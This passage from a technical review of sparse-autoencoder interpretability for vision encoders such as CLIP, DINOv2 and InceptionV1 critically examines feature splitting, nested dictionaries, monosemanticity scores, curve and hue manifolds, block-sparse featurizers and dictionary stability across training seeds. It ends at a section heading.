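This difference affects splitting because the strongest latents can differ from image to image, so no particular latent has to be general. With $k = 1$, the narrow "zebra stripes" atom would reconstruct a zebra patch perfectly, whereas the broad "stripes" atom would leave half of it unreconstructed. The loss could therefore favour the narrow latent, while fixed prefixes favour the broad one. As evidence of a hierarchy, Zaigrajew and colleagues show that the reconstruction keeps improving as they add latents back in order of strength. This shows that the strongest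 latents account for most of the vector, but they need not have broader meanings.

The autoencoders were trained on one vector per image, CLIP's final output for web photographs from CC3M, and tested on ImageNet. The main encoder was ViT-L/14, whose output has 768 numbers, and the dictionaries had 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 latents. The table gives results for the smallest dictionary, with the published sparsity converted into an approximate number of active latents.

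| Autoencoder | Active latents per image | Variance missed | Latents dead in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong L1 penalty | 490 | 18.5% | 0 |
| ReLU, weaker L1 penalty | 2,160 | 0.4% | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 310 | 17.2% | 335 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 610 | 1.1% | 296 |
| MSAE, more weight on small $k$ | 1,050 | 0.7% | 4 |
| MSAE, equal weights | 1,550 | 0.2% | 22 |

The TopK rows have more active latents than $k$, presumably because the limit was off during testing. MSAE offers a better compromise than the ReLU versions and has very few dead latents. But a code with 1,050 active latents is longer than the 768 numbers it represents, so an almost perfect reconstruction is not surprising. The code doesn't get shorter in larger dictionaries either. With more weight on small $k$, the share of active latents falls from 17% in the smallest dictionary to 7% in the largest, but their number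 rises from about 1,050 to about 1,800.

Like Discover-then-Name, Zaigrajew and colleagues named latents by comparing the latents' atoms with words. They used frequent single words from web captions and set stricter conditions. The cosine similarity had to exceed 0.42, the best match had to be at least twice as similar as the runner-up, and each latent could have only one word. They also inspected the best matches by hand. The table shows how many concepts met all the conditions.

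| Autoencoder | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents | 24,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong L1 penalty | 97 | 31 | 16 |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 134 | 126 | 127 |
| MSAE, more weight on small $k$ | 140 | 132 | 121 |
| MSAE, equal weights | 125 | 128 | 98 |

Quadrupling the dictionary size added no named concepts, and the sparser TopK version had more named concepts than the Matryoshka autoencoder (MSAE) at every size. Even in the best MSAE dictionary, the 140 named concepts correspond to only 2.3% of the latents.

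The runner-up condition makes it uncertain whether the decline from 140 to 121 reflects splitting. The paper describes the runner-up as another word, although one of its examples compares two latents for the same word. Colour latents could have trouble meeting the condition under either reading. If the runner-up is another word, a good blue latent could fail because it should match "blue", "blau" and "bleu", which are all in the vocabulary, about equally well. If the runner-up is another latent, a dictionary that divides blue into several shades would have several latents that match "blue" about equally well, and all of them could fail. The count could therefore fall because of splitting, because of the vocabulary, or because the latents really are harder to interpret.

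The paper mentions simple textures and colours among its concepts, along with groups of three, lights in darkness, Ireland and Germany, but doesn't sort the concepts into colours, textures and shapes. The clearest shape is "heart". The captions that activate this latent most strongly describe a heart-shaped circuit, flag and wine holder, but also include "love is in the air", which mentions no shape. Like PatchSAE's latent for "blue", it responds to an idea as well as an appearance.

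In a test on the CelebA portraits, Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CLIP's vectors and raised individual latents. Raising "blonde" moved the prediction towards female, and raising "bearded" moved it towards male. The latents for "black" and "ginger" hair showed no clear association with gender. The "blonde" result agrees with the earlier removal experiment, in which CLIP's gender predictions also depended on blond hair.

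### A score based on image similarity

Word matching can't assess a latent that has no word. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* instead measures how similar the images are that activate a latent. A separate encoder, DINOv2, turns each of $N$ test images into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$. For each latent, the activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde{a}_n$. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

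$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but the paper's reported scores near 1 are possible only with the version above.

In a user study, 71 people compared pairs of units by looking at each unit's top 16 images and choosing the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study covered 1,000 pairs, with three answers per pair. The majority agreed with the score in 56% of pairs when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and in more than 90% when they differed by at least 0.5.

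The autoencoders used the class token of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and kept an average of 20 active latents. One type was an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, and the other added nested prefixes. The table gives results for CLIP's final output.

| Latents (expansion factor) | Best score, ordinary / nested | Mean score, ordinary / nested | Variance recovered, ordinary / nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (1) | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 70.1% / 66.8% |
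| 3,072 (4) | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 77.1% / 74.1% |
| 12,288 (16) | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 78.6% / 77.6% |

The nested dictionaries score higher and reconstruct slightly less, as the stripes example would suggest. The best score rises with each increase in dictionary size, but it is also the maximum over more latents. The mean peaks at factor 4 and drops to 0.13 at factor 64, where the best score is 1.00 and the worst is negative. These extremes probably come from latents that respond to very few images, since a latent active on only two near-identical photographs scores close to 1. The number of active latents matters more than dictionary size. In a comparison of nested dictionaries, the mean score rose from 0.07 with 50 active latents to 0.37 with one, while the variance recovered fell from 75% to 31%.

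CLIP's own neurons all score about 0.0135, but this exaggerates their disadvantage compared with sparse latents. A neuron has some value for every image, and after rescaling most images get a moderate weight, so its score is close to the average similarity between any two photographs. A sparse latent is zero on most images, so those images don't affect its score. The gap therefore partly reflects sparsity itself, regardless of what the top images show.

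### A yellow bus and a yellow flower

The score is also biased against colour latents. Suppose a latent responds equally to many photographs of yellow buses and as many of yellow flowers, and that the similarity is 0.7 between two images of the same kind of object and 0 otherwise. Half the pairs show the same kind of object, so the latent scores 0.35. If the dictionary splits it into "yellow bus" and "yellow flower", each part scores 0.7. A latent that responds equally to ten kinds of yellow object scores only 0.07, although it represents yellow more purely than the other latents do.

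Like label entropy, the score doesn't distinguish a colour latent from a mixture of unrelated objects. In this example, a latent for buses and flowers of every colour would also score 0.35. The real penalty for a colour latent depends on how much colour information DINOv2's vectors retain, because the vectors for two yellow objects may be slightly more similar than those for two objects of different colours. The score's agreement with people doesn't remove the problem, because people asked which set is focused on the same thing will probably choose sixteen koalas over a set of buses, lemons and flowers, unless they think to look for a shared colour.

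This makes the low scores of earlier layers difficult to interpret. In nested dictionaries of factor 4, the mean score is 0.05 at layer 11 and 0.23 at layer 22. The latents at layer 11 may be more mixed, or more of them may represent patterns and colours found on many objects. The paper includes a latent for polka dots and one for a rainbow, both from a dictionary trained on patch tokens. Raising either one made LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's patch vectors, write article titles that mentioned what appears in the images that activate that latent most strongly.

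The paper's test of uniqueness can also miss splitting. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents, only about 16,000 of the roughly 75 million pairs shared any of their top 16 images. This rules out many exact duplicates, but latents for zebra stripes and shirt stripes would share no images even if both were fragments of one broader feature.

### Comparing nested levels with the tree of life

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes a dictionary of 1,536 latents trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs classified by taxonomy. The dictionary's prefixes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. For each latent, the researchers took every pair of its top 16 images and found the smallest group that contains both species. They then averaged the depth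 of these groups, where a kingdom has depth 1 and a family depth 5.

| Latents added at this level | Average depth | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 4–16 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 17–69 | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 70–359 | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 360–1,536 | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Later latents tend to be narrower, but the average depth falls from the first level to the second, and the averages span little more than one step of the taxonomy. If the levels corresponded to biological ranks, the first three latents would have an average depth near 1 instead of 3.33, though an average of only three latents is not very reliable. There is also little reason to expect CLIP to follow the taxonomy. A broad latent for green foliage or underwater scenes would be useful for reconstruction, but it would combine species that biologists would not group together.

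The values in the last column rise fourfold from the first level to the last, as the latents become more specialised. A "bird" latent can be just as monosemantic as a "kingfisher" latent, but its images are less alike, so it scores lower. Replacing broad latents with narrow ones therefore tends to raise the score, so a higher score in a larger dictionary can't be evidence against splitting.

### 8,192 nested latents on CLIP's patches

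In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) applied nested prefixes to patches, where colours and textures can be located. Their dictionary has 8,192 latents, in six groups that grow from about 65 latents to about 4,450. It uses an average of 12 latents per patch, compared with PatchSAE's 149. It was trained on about two billion patches from the web collection CC12M, encoded by a CLIP ViT-B/16. Before training, a small extra layer averages the vectors of patches that the encoder DINO represents similarly. This reduces noise but may also remove small differences in shade or texture within an object.

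The group also looked for explicit links between broad and narrow latents. Write $A_{jp}$ for the activation of latent $j$ on patch $p$. The strength of the link from a possible parent $i$ to a child $j$ is the share of the child's total activation that falls on patches where the parent is active too:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\ i, j\ \text{active}} A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\ j\ \text{active}} A_{jp}}$$

The method links two features only if the share is at least 0.75. Suppose "zebra stripes" has activations of 2, 1, 1 and 1 on four patches, and "stripes" is active on the first three. The share is (2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8, so "stripes" counts as a parent. If "zebra stripes" had absorbed these patches, "stripes" would be inactive on them and the method would find no link.

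The resulting links include parts as well as kinds. "Motor car" leads to "alloy wheels" and then to "rim", while "vintage lace" leads to particular types of lace and related materials. Participants in a user study rated most pairs as mostly or fully related. GPT-5.5 judged the direction of 1,000 links. It found both latents consistent in 727 pairs and a clear direction in 376, and its direction matched the method's in 300 of those. That is 80% of the clear cases but only 30% of all the links, so many links are associations without an obvious order.

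These links show that some broad latents stay active alongside narrower ones. They don't show how often absorption occurs, because absorbed pairs never appear in the list. Wittenmayer and colleagues also compared the nested dictionary with an ordinary BatchTopK one, and latents in the two matched outlined object parts and regions almost equally well. As dictionary size increased from about 4,000 to 16,000 latents, ImageNet accuracy rose, while a consistency measure based on DINOv2 features fell. Neither comparison follows individual latents from one dictionary to the next, as the language-model work did with "Lily". A test for stripes could use the same labelled patches at each size and check whether the broad stripe latent still responds to zebras.

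Nesting makes latents harder to name, because a later latent's atom represents only what its parents leave out and may not resemble any word for the full concept. The atom of a latent for baked potatoes, when compared with words on its own, matched "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Adding the parent atom for "potatoes" produced the right name. In the stripes example, the zebra atom would be $a$ alone, and only $s + a$ would correspond to "zebra stripes".

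Wittenmayer and colleagues named latents from a much larger vocabulary than MSAE's, including adjectives and phrases. GPT-5-mini judged their names more accurate than MSAE's on everyday photographs. But latents for geometric forms and textures that have no common word were still named after objects with a similar shape, such as "pigs knuckles". Counting shape words among the labels would therefore miss some of the dictionary's shape latents.

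## Curves and lighting: how dictionaries divide attributes that vary continuously

A larger dictionary may replace one latent for stripes with separate latents for zebras and shirts, which are different kinds of object. The direction a curve faces varies continuously and has no natural divisions, but a dictionary of separate latents still has to divide it.

Researchers have followed this problem furthest in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that classifies ImageNet pictures. Its curve detectors were already its best-understood neurons before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on the network. *Curve Circuits* (2021) had worked out the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it by hand, with artificial neurons that respond to drawn curves much as the originals do. Vision transformers have curve detectors too, but those were found with a dictionary, so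 they can't serve as an independent check on one.

### Ten neurons with gaps between them

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study curves because they are easy to draw at any angle and because the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. They studied ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves facing one direction, and its response falls off in a bell shape as the curve rotates away from that direction. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference, and the neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii. The most effective drawn curves raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average.

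One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, to check that a typical neuron detects curves. Images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. Many of the remaining images contained faint curves that the researcher had missed.

The ten neurons' preferred directions are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and several smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different directions, partly fill the gaps.

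Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, including 3b, and tested the latents on the same kind of drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves in several of the directions that no single neuron covered. Gorton also looked at images from ten levels of activation instead of only the strongest, which makes the labels more trustworthy than most.

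The autoencoder split one double curve neuron mainly into three latents, for left curves, right curves and both. Gorton suspected that the latent for both was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, that latent weakened and the other two grew stronger. The choice of penalty therefore partly determines which curve latents a dictionary contains. Gorton calls the work a very early report and supports it with examples rather than a systematic survey.

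In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a related sparse network to predict the activations for rotated copies of an image from those for the original. This grouped latents into families whose members are rotated versions of each other. A curve latent matched itself only after a full turn, whereas a line latent matched itself after half a turn, since a line looks the same upside down.

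### Why there is no right number of orientation latents

Gorton's result may not be a discovery of missing detectors. A calculation on a circle shows that an autoencoder would fill the gaps in a set of direction detectors even if the network stored direction as one continuous quantity.

Suppose that the activation for a curve is a point on a circle of radius 1, and that its angle gives the direction the curve faces. The dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced atoms on this circle, and only one may be active at a time. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest atom is best reconstructed with a strength of $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. Each atom covers the points up to $\pi/n$ on either side, so the average error is

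$$E(n) = \frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

An autoencoder with an L1 penalty can instead reconstruct every point exactly by combining the two nearest atoms. The sum of their strengths averages $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$, which approaches 1 as the number of atoms $n$ grows.

| Latents on the circle | Stretch covered by each | Mean squared error, one active | Mean L1 penalty, two active |
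|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Both measures improve with each added latent, but by less each time. Once the number of latents, $n$, is more than a few, the error is close to $\pi^2/3n^2$, so doubling $n$ cuts the error to about a quarter. There is no single correct number of orientation features.

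The number of latents a dictionary uses for direction depends on how much they would reduce the error elsewhere. The $n$th latent on the circle reduces the error by about $6.6/n^3$. Suppose curves appear in 10% of positions, and the best alternative is a latent for a simple feature of the same strength that appears in one position in 100,000. The dictionary should then use about 40 latents for direction before adding one for the other feature. If that feature is ten times rarer, the number rises to about 87. A larger dictionary has room for rarer features, so it should also contain more curve latents for the same network.

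### When tiling uses up the dictionary

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The latents tiled the circle, each active on its own arc, and the loss fell slightly as their number grew. The researchers wanted to know whether a large dictionary could waste most of its latents this way and miss rarer features.

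Their model has two quantities. The frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that features become rare more quickly. Giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, common manifolds keep absorbing latents and

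$$\text{features found} \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only 25 times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

An attribute that varies around a plain circle, such as hue, is unlikely to use up a dictionary. The error on a circle falls as $n^{-2}$, so $\beta$ is 2, well above Michaud and colleagues' tentative estimates of $\alpha$, which are about 0.5 to 0.7 and are based on language-model dictionaries. But they measured a $\beta$ of only about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, so an attribute that varies in many ways at once, such as a texture that varies in spacing, angle, contrast and colour, might use up a dictionary.

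The same study contains the best evidence against tiling. Real features vary in intensity; a curve, for example, can be faint or bold. When Michaud and colleagues trained on points at varying distances from the centre, adding more than about two latents per dimension stopped improving the loss. A circle spans two dimensions, so that means four latents, one at each end of two axes, with every direction a mixture of two neighbouring latents.

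The likely reason is that these autoencoders switch a latent on when the activation's component along the latent's direction passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an activation of length 1 turns the latent on if it lies within 26° of that direction. An activation of length 2 does so within 63°, and one of length 0.5 never does. A latent that covers a narrow range of directions at one intensity therefore covers a wider range at a higher intensity and may cover none at a lower one. TopK autoencoders choose latents by rank, which doesn't change when the whole activation gets stronger, so their latents may still tile the range of directions.

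Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of tiling in InceptionV1 with a dictionary of 7,680 latents. Many latents in layer 3b pointed in almost the same direction as another latent, as they would on a finely tiled manifold. But these may be duplicates, because the L1 penalty doesn't discourage an autoencoder from splitting a latent into two identical copies. The study doesn't establish whether real dictionaries lose rare features to tiling.

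### Hue and roundness

The colour and roundness latents described so far come without tuning curves, so we can only infer whether dictionaries divide hue and roundness in the same way. There is some evidence about how the encoders themselves arrange colours. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compared eleven encoders with graded human colour structure, in which a colour can be partly orange and partly red. It found such structure in the early layers of all eleven, including CLIP and DINOv2, but agreement tended to fall with depth in DINOv2.

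*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) describes related work on the networks that compress pictures for image generators. That work used uniformly coloured images and found one axis for intensity and two opponent axes for hue. The two hue axes form a plane, where the angle could represent hue and the distance from the centre could represent saturation. But uniformly coloured images don't show how a network encodes colour together with the content of a real photograph.

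If CLIP has a plane like this, its "yellow" latent could be a tile, covering a range of hues whose limits depend on the dictionary. Eight latents would each cover 45° of hue and sixteen would each cover 22.5°, so the number of latents would not be a measure of how many colours CLIP distinguishes. Because saturation also varies, an L1 dictionary might instead use four latents, at the ends of two axes, and represent orange as a mixture of yellow and red. Testing the latent on patches ranging from yellow to red could distinguish these cases. A narrow tile would switch off soon after yellow, whereas a latent at the end of an axis would fade gradually and still be at 71% of full strength 45° away.

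Roundness ranges from a straight edge to a complete circle, whereas hue has no end points. In CLIP, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labelled one latent for round objects and a later one for round clocks. Those labels don't show whether an oval clock activates the same latent weakly or another latent strongly. In InceptionV1, curve neurons respond to tight bends over a wider range of angles than to shallow ones, because a tight bend contains more directions. A dictionary may therefore be unable to divide roundness and direction independently.

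### Captured, shattered or diluted

An autoencoder can also represent a manifold without tiling it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that a dictionary captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it. They call the manifold shattered if different latents cover different stretches of it with almost no overlap, and diluted if many overlapping latents are active and no small group is enough to reconstruct it.

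They first tested this on artificial data containing 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four present in each sample. TopK autoencoders with 512 latents captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and when more were active, redundant latents appeared on the same manifold. The right setting was easy to find because the researchers knew how many manifolds each sample contained, which nobody knows for a photograph.

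Their tests on a real network used the language model Llama-3.1-8B, not an image encoder. They trained five types of autoencoder and examined attributes such as temperature, age, day of the week and colour. For each manifold, they added latents one by one and measured how much of it they could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, then levelled off, as expected under dilution.

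The colour manifold came from about 900 prompts containing hexadecimal colour codes. The activations formed a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as the other dimension. Moving an activation along this surface changed the model's predicted colour words smoothly, so the model does use the continuous arrangement. Individual latents had mixed selectivity for hue instead of each covering one distinct range of hues. The model's input was text, so the result doesn't show how an image encoder represents coloured pixels, but it is some evidence that dictionaries don't divide hue neatly.

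After training, Bhalla and colleagues could partly regroup the latents that divide an attribute by looking for those that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the colour and temperature groups. Comparing the latents' directions did not, because two latents that cover distant parts of a circle needn't point in similar directions. The researchers regard this regrouping as a workaround, because latents with mixed selectivity make it unreliable.

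### One block for the whole curve

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the autoencoder instead. In their block-sparse featurizers, the basic unit is a block of $b$ directions that switch on and off together. The code $z$ consists of $G$ blocks, each with its own short vector $z_g$, and the main versions keep only the $k$ blocks with the longest vectors:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ blocks with the largest } \lVert z_g \rVert_2$$

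Here $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$. The numbers in $z_g$ can be negative, unlike the codes of an ordinary autoencoder. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the attribute is present, and its direction indicates the attribute's value.

In a two-dimensional block for hue, suppose red is $(1, 0)$ and yellow is $(0, 1)$. A strong orange is $(0.71, 0.71)$, and an orange half as strong is $(0.35, 0.35)$. The block can distinguish a weak red, $(0.5, 0)$, from a strong orange, which the strength of a single "red" latent can't do. It also reconstructs every point on the circle exactly, so dividing the circle would not improve the reconstruction.

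Larger blocks always improve the reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues needed another way to choose the block size. They calculated the number of bits needed to transmit an activation, including which units are active, their values and the remaining error. Blocks save the most bits on identifying the active units. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an ordinary autoencoder with the same total number of directions has 24,576 atoms, and identifying the 48 active ones takes about 497 bits.

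They first tested the method on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them curved manifolds, mixed four at a time. One block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in a feature, depending on the version, while a TopK autoencoder recovered about 53%. The best possible score was 99%. The test favours blocks in two ways. Its data fit the method's assumption that an activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional manifolds. The score also counts only as many TopK atoms as the feature has dimensions, so eight atoms that tile a circle well would score badly because only two would count. The low TopK score therefore shows that the representation is scattered across atoms, not that it loses the information.

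In a test on a real network, InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with blocks of 16 dimensions and found one block that responded to curves facing every direction. The neurons and Gorton's latents each respond to a narrow range of directions, but this block's activations trace a single closed path as a drawn curve turns through 360°.

The path is more complicated than a circle. Fel and colleagues separated it into Fourier modes, which are components that repeat a whole number of times during a full turn:

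$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega} \big(a_\omega \cos\omega\theta + b_\omega \sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The mode with $\omega = 1$ distinguishes all directions. The mode with $\omega = 2$ repeats every 180°, so it has the same value for a curve that faces up and one that faces down. The mode with $\omega = 3$ repeats every 120°. The table shows the percentage of the variation that each mode accounts for.

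| Activation | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 2$ | $\omega = 3$ | $\omega = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the network's raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| the curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| a plain circle with added noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last row is a check on whether noise could produce the higher modes. Fel and colleagues passed a plain circle with a matching amount of noise through the same block, and almost nothing appeared in any single higher mode, so the modes come from the network. The second mode may also explain why some curve neurons respond again when a curve turns by 180°.

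The higher modes make nearby directions easier to tell apart. On a plain circle, two curves 45° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.71. With the block's first three modes, the similarity is about 0.37 if each mode is treated as an even circle. An ordinary latent can therefore cover only a narrower range of directions than the plain-circle calculation suggests, so a dictionary needs more latents to reach the same error.

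Fel and colleagues conclude that the separate curve latents are an artifact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. That goes too far for the neurons, which have narrow responses even without an autoencoder. Evenly spaced neurons with bell-shaped responses would also produce the higher modes, and narrower bells would make those modes stronger. The block and the ten neurons can both be accurate descriptions of the same activity. Similarly, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a language model tracks its position in a line of text both as a family of separate features and as movement along one manifold.

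### Textures, sunlight and shadows in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues also trained block-sparse featurizers on patches from the last layer of DINOv3. They report that a typical block uses two to four dimensions, even when 16 are available. They measured this with the stable rank, which is roughly the total variation divided by the variation along the strongest direction, so it gives little weight to minor directions. They also report the effective rank, a broader measure, which is about ten of the 16 dimensions for two of the three versions. About three dimensions is therefore a reasonable estimate for the main variation within a block, but not for all of it.

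The bit counts are also less decisive about block size. The version whose blocks consist of perpendicular directions needed the fewest bits with two to four dimensions per block. In another version, the best number of dimensions ranged from one to three, and a block with one dimension is an ordinary latent. Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size, because the bit counts differed little near the minimum.

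Several blocks represent variation in texture. One runs from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets, and when the researchers generated images to match points along it, the surface changed gradually. Others cover animal fur and markings, bedding, foliage and repeated manufactured patterns. These examples show that texture can vary smoothly within a block. Because they were selected and have no controlled scale, they don't show how accurately a block measures properties such as the spacing of stripes.

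Lighting is easier to control. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all twelve. One block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for every model, so they don't depend on one object's shape.

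The sunlight block is better supported than most colour or texture latents because its strength follows a known physical quantity as the sun moves. But that strength is a single number, the length of the block's vector, and an ordinary latent also has a strength. Fel and colleagues say that an ordinary autoencoder would split lighting into many latents, one for each region and intensity, but they don't report a comparison on these images. They also chose the two blocks by how well they matched the same renderings, although agreement across twelve different objects makes coincidence less likely.

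They intervened only on SDXL, an image generator, where moving within a block produced different versions of a pretzel, a hat or a cup of coffee. They did not change the DINOv3 blocks to see whether the model's output changed, so the lighting results show that DINOv3 represents sunlight and shadow, but not what it uses them for.

### What a narrow latent still does better

The evidence for blocks comes from a few attributes. Fel and colleagues tested blocks on controlled images of curves and lighting, but not on images that vary hue, stripe spacing or the tightness of a bend in small steps. They also used InceptionV1, which has no patch grid like the one that affects early latents in vision transformers, and this limits how far the results apply to those models. Most of the researchers behind this account of manifolds work at or with the company Goodfire, so independent replication would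 be valuable.

Some comparisons give blocks an advantage that has little to do with manifolds. In one test, Fel and colleagues chose the single block or latent that best detected each ImageNet class, and blocks did better than ordinary latents at every level of sparsity. But they used the class labels to fit the best direction inside each block, while an ordinary latent has only one direction. When they trained classifiers on the complete codes, blocks did better than DINOv3's original activations at recognising ImageNet classes, but only came close to them at outlining objects and estimating depth.

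Narrow latents are also easier to name. "Yellow" or "a curve that opens upwards" describes a latent well enough for someone to recognise it in new images. A block called "hue" or "curve direction" needs a second description of what each part of it means. The block's axes don't supply that description, because rotating them together changes the numbers in the code but not the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues instead use the directions of greatest variation as axes and display them as colours on the image, but these axes need not correspond to anything a person would name.

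A narrow latent also makes simple edits easier. The user who lowered "blue feathers" in a picture of a blue jay had one number to change. With a colour block, they would have to decide which point to move to, though that choice would be useful for turning the feathers gradually from blue to green. A latent that covers only part of the hue circle may be enough to test whether a classifier relies on blue, provided someone has measured where the latent's response begins and ends.

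## Archetypal autoencoders and the disagreement between training runs

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so the same encoder, images and settings can produce a different dictionary when the seed changes. For example, one run might learn a latent for yellow, while the next learns one for orange instead. Both latents may describe CLIP or DINOv2 correctly, but chance during training decided which range of hues each one covers.

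### Matching the atoms of two runs

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one run has nothing to do with latent 12 in another. To compare two dictionaries, researchers pair each atom of the first with exactly one atom of the second, using the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The average cosine of these pairs is the stability score. For two dictionaries with $n$ atoms each, $d_i$ and $d'_i$, all of length 1, it is

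$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

The pairing with the highest average cosine doesn't always match an atom with its nearest neighbour. Suppose atom A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two atoms of the other run, and atom B has cosines of 0.7 and 0.1. If A is paired with its nearest neighbour, B's cosine is 0.1 and the average is 0.5. Swapping the partners gives 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.75. Identical dictionaries score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.1 instead of 0 because, among thousands of random directions, most atoms can be paired with one that is slightly similar.

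In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained several kinds of dictionary on DINOv2's ImageNet patches, four times each, changing only the random seed. The table covers dictionaries with 2,000 latents, about 90% of which are inactive at a time. Convex NMF, an older method, builds its atoms from averages of the data, as the archetypal autoencoder does.

| Method | Stability | Variance recovered | Average cosine of an atom with the closest real activation |
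|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 89.5% | 0.45 |
| L1 autoencoder | 0.71 | 83.9% | 0.55 |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% | 0.91 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% | 0.94 |

The archetypal version appears to combine the stability of the older method with the reconstruction quality of TopK.

An average score of about 0.5 doesn't show how many concepts return in a new run, although Fel and colleagues interpret it to mean, as a first approximation, that half do. If four pairs of atoms have cosines of 1, 1, 0.08 and 0.08, the score is 0.54 and two of the four atoms have returned exactly. If all four pairs have a cosine of 0.54, the score is the same but no atom has returned, since each is 57° away from its partner. In the study, the closest pair of TopK atoms had a cosine of 0.993, while the second most important latent for rabbits in one run had no match in another run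 with a cosine above 0.58.

The share of close pairs is more informative than the average. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five L1 autoencoders in each of several settings, on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, an encoder that learns from images and text much as CLIP does. Li called a match strong if the cosine between the atoms and the cosine between the encoder directions, which determine what the latents respond to, were both above 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, which also requires the atoms and the encoder directions to lead to the same pairing. By Li's criterion, 20% of matches were strong at layer 6 of DINOv2, 52% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 79% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. "About half" is therefore not a general rule, even for one encoder.

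### Atoms made from averages of real patches

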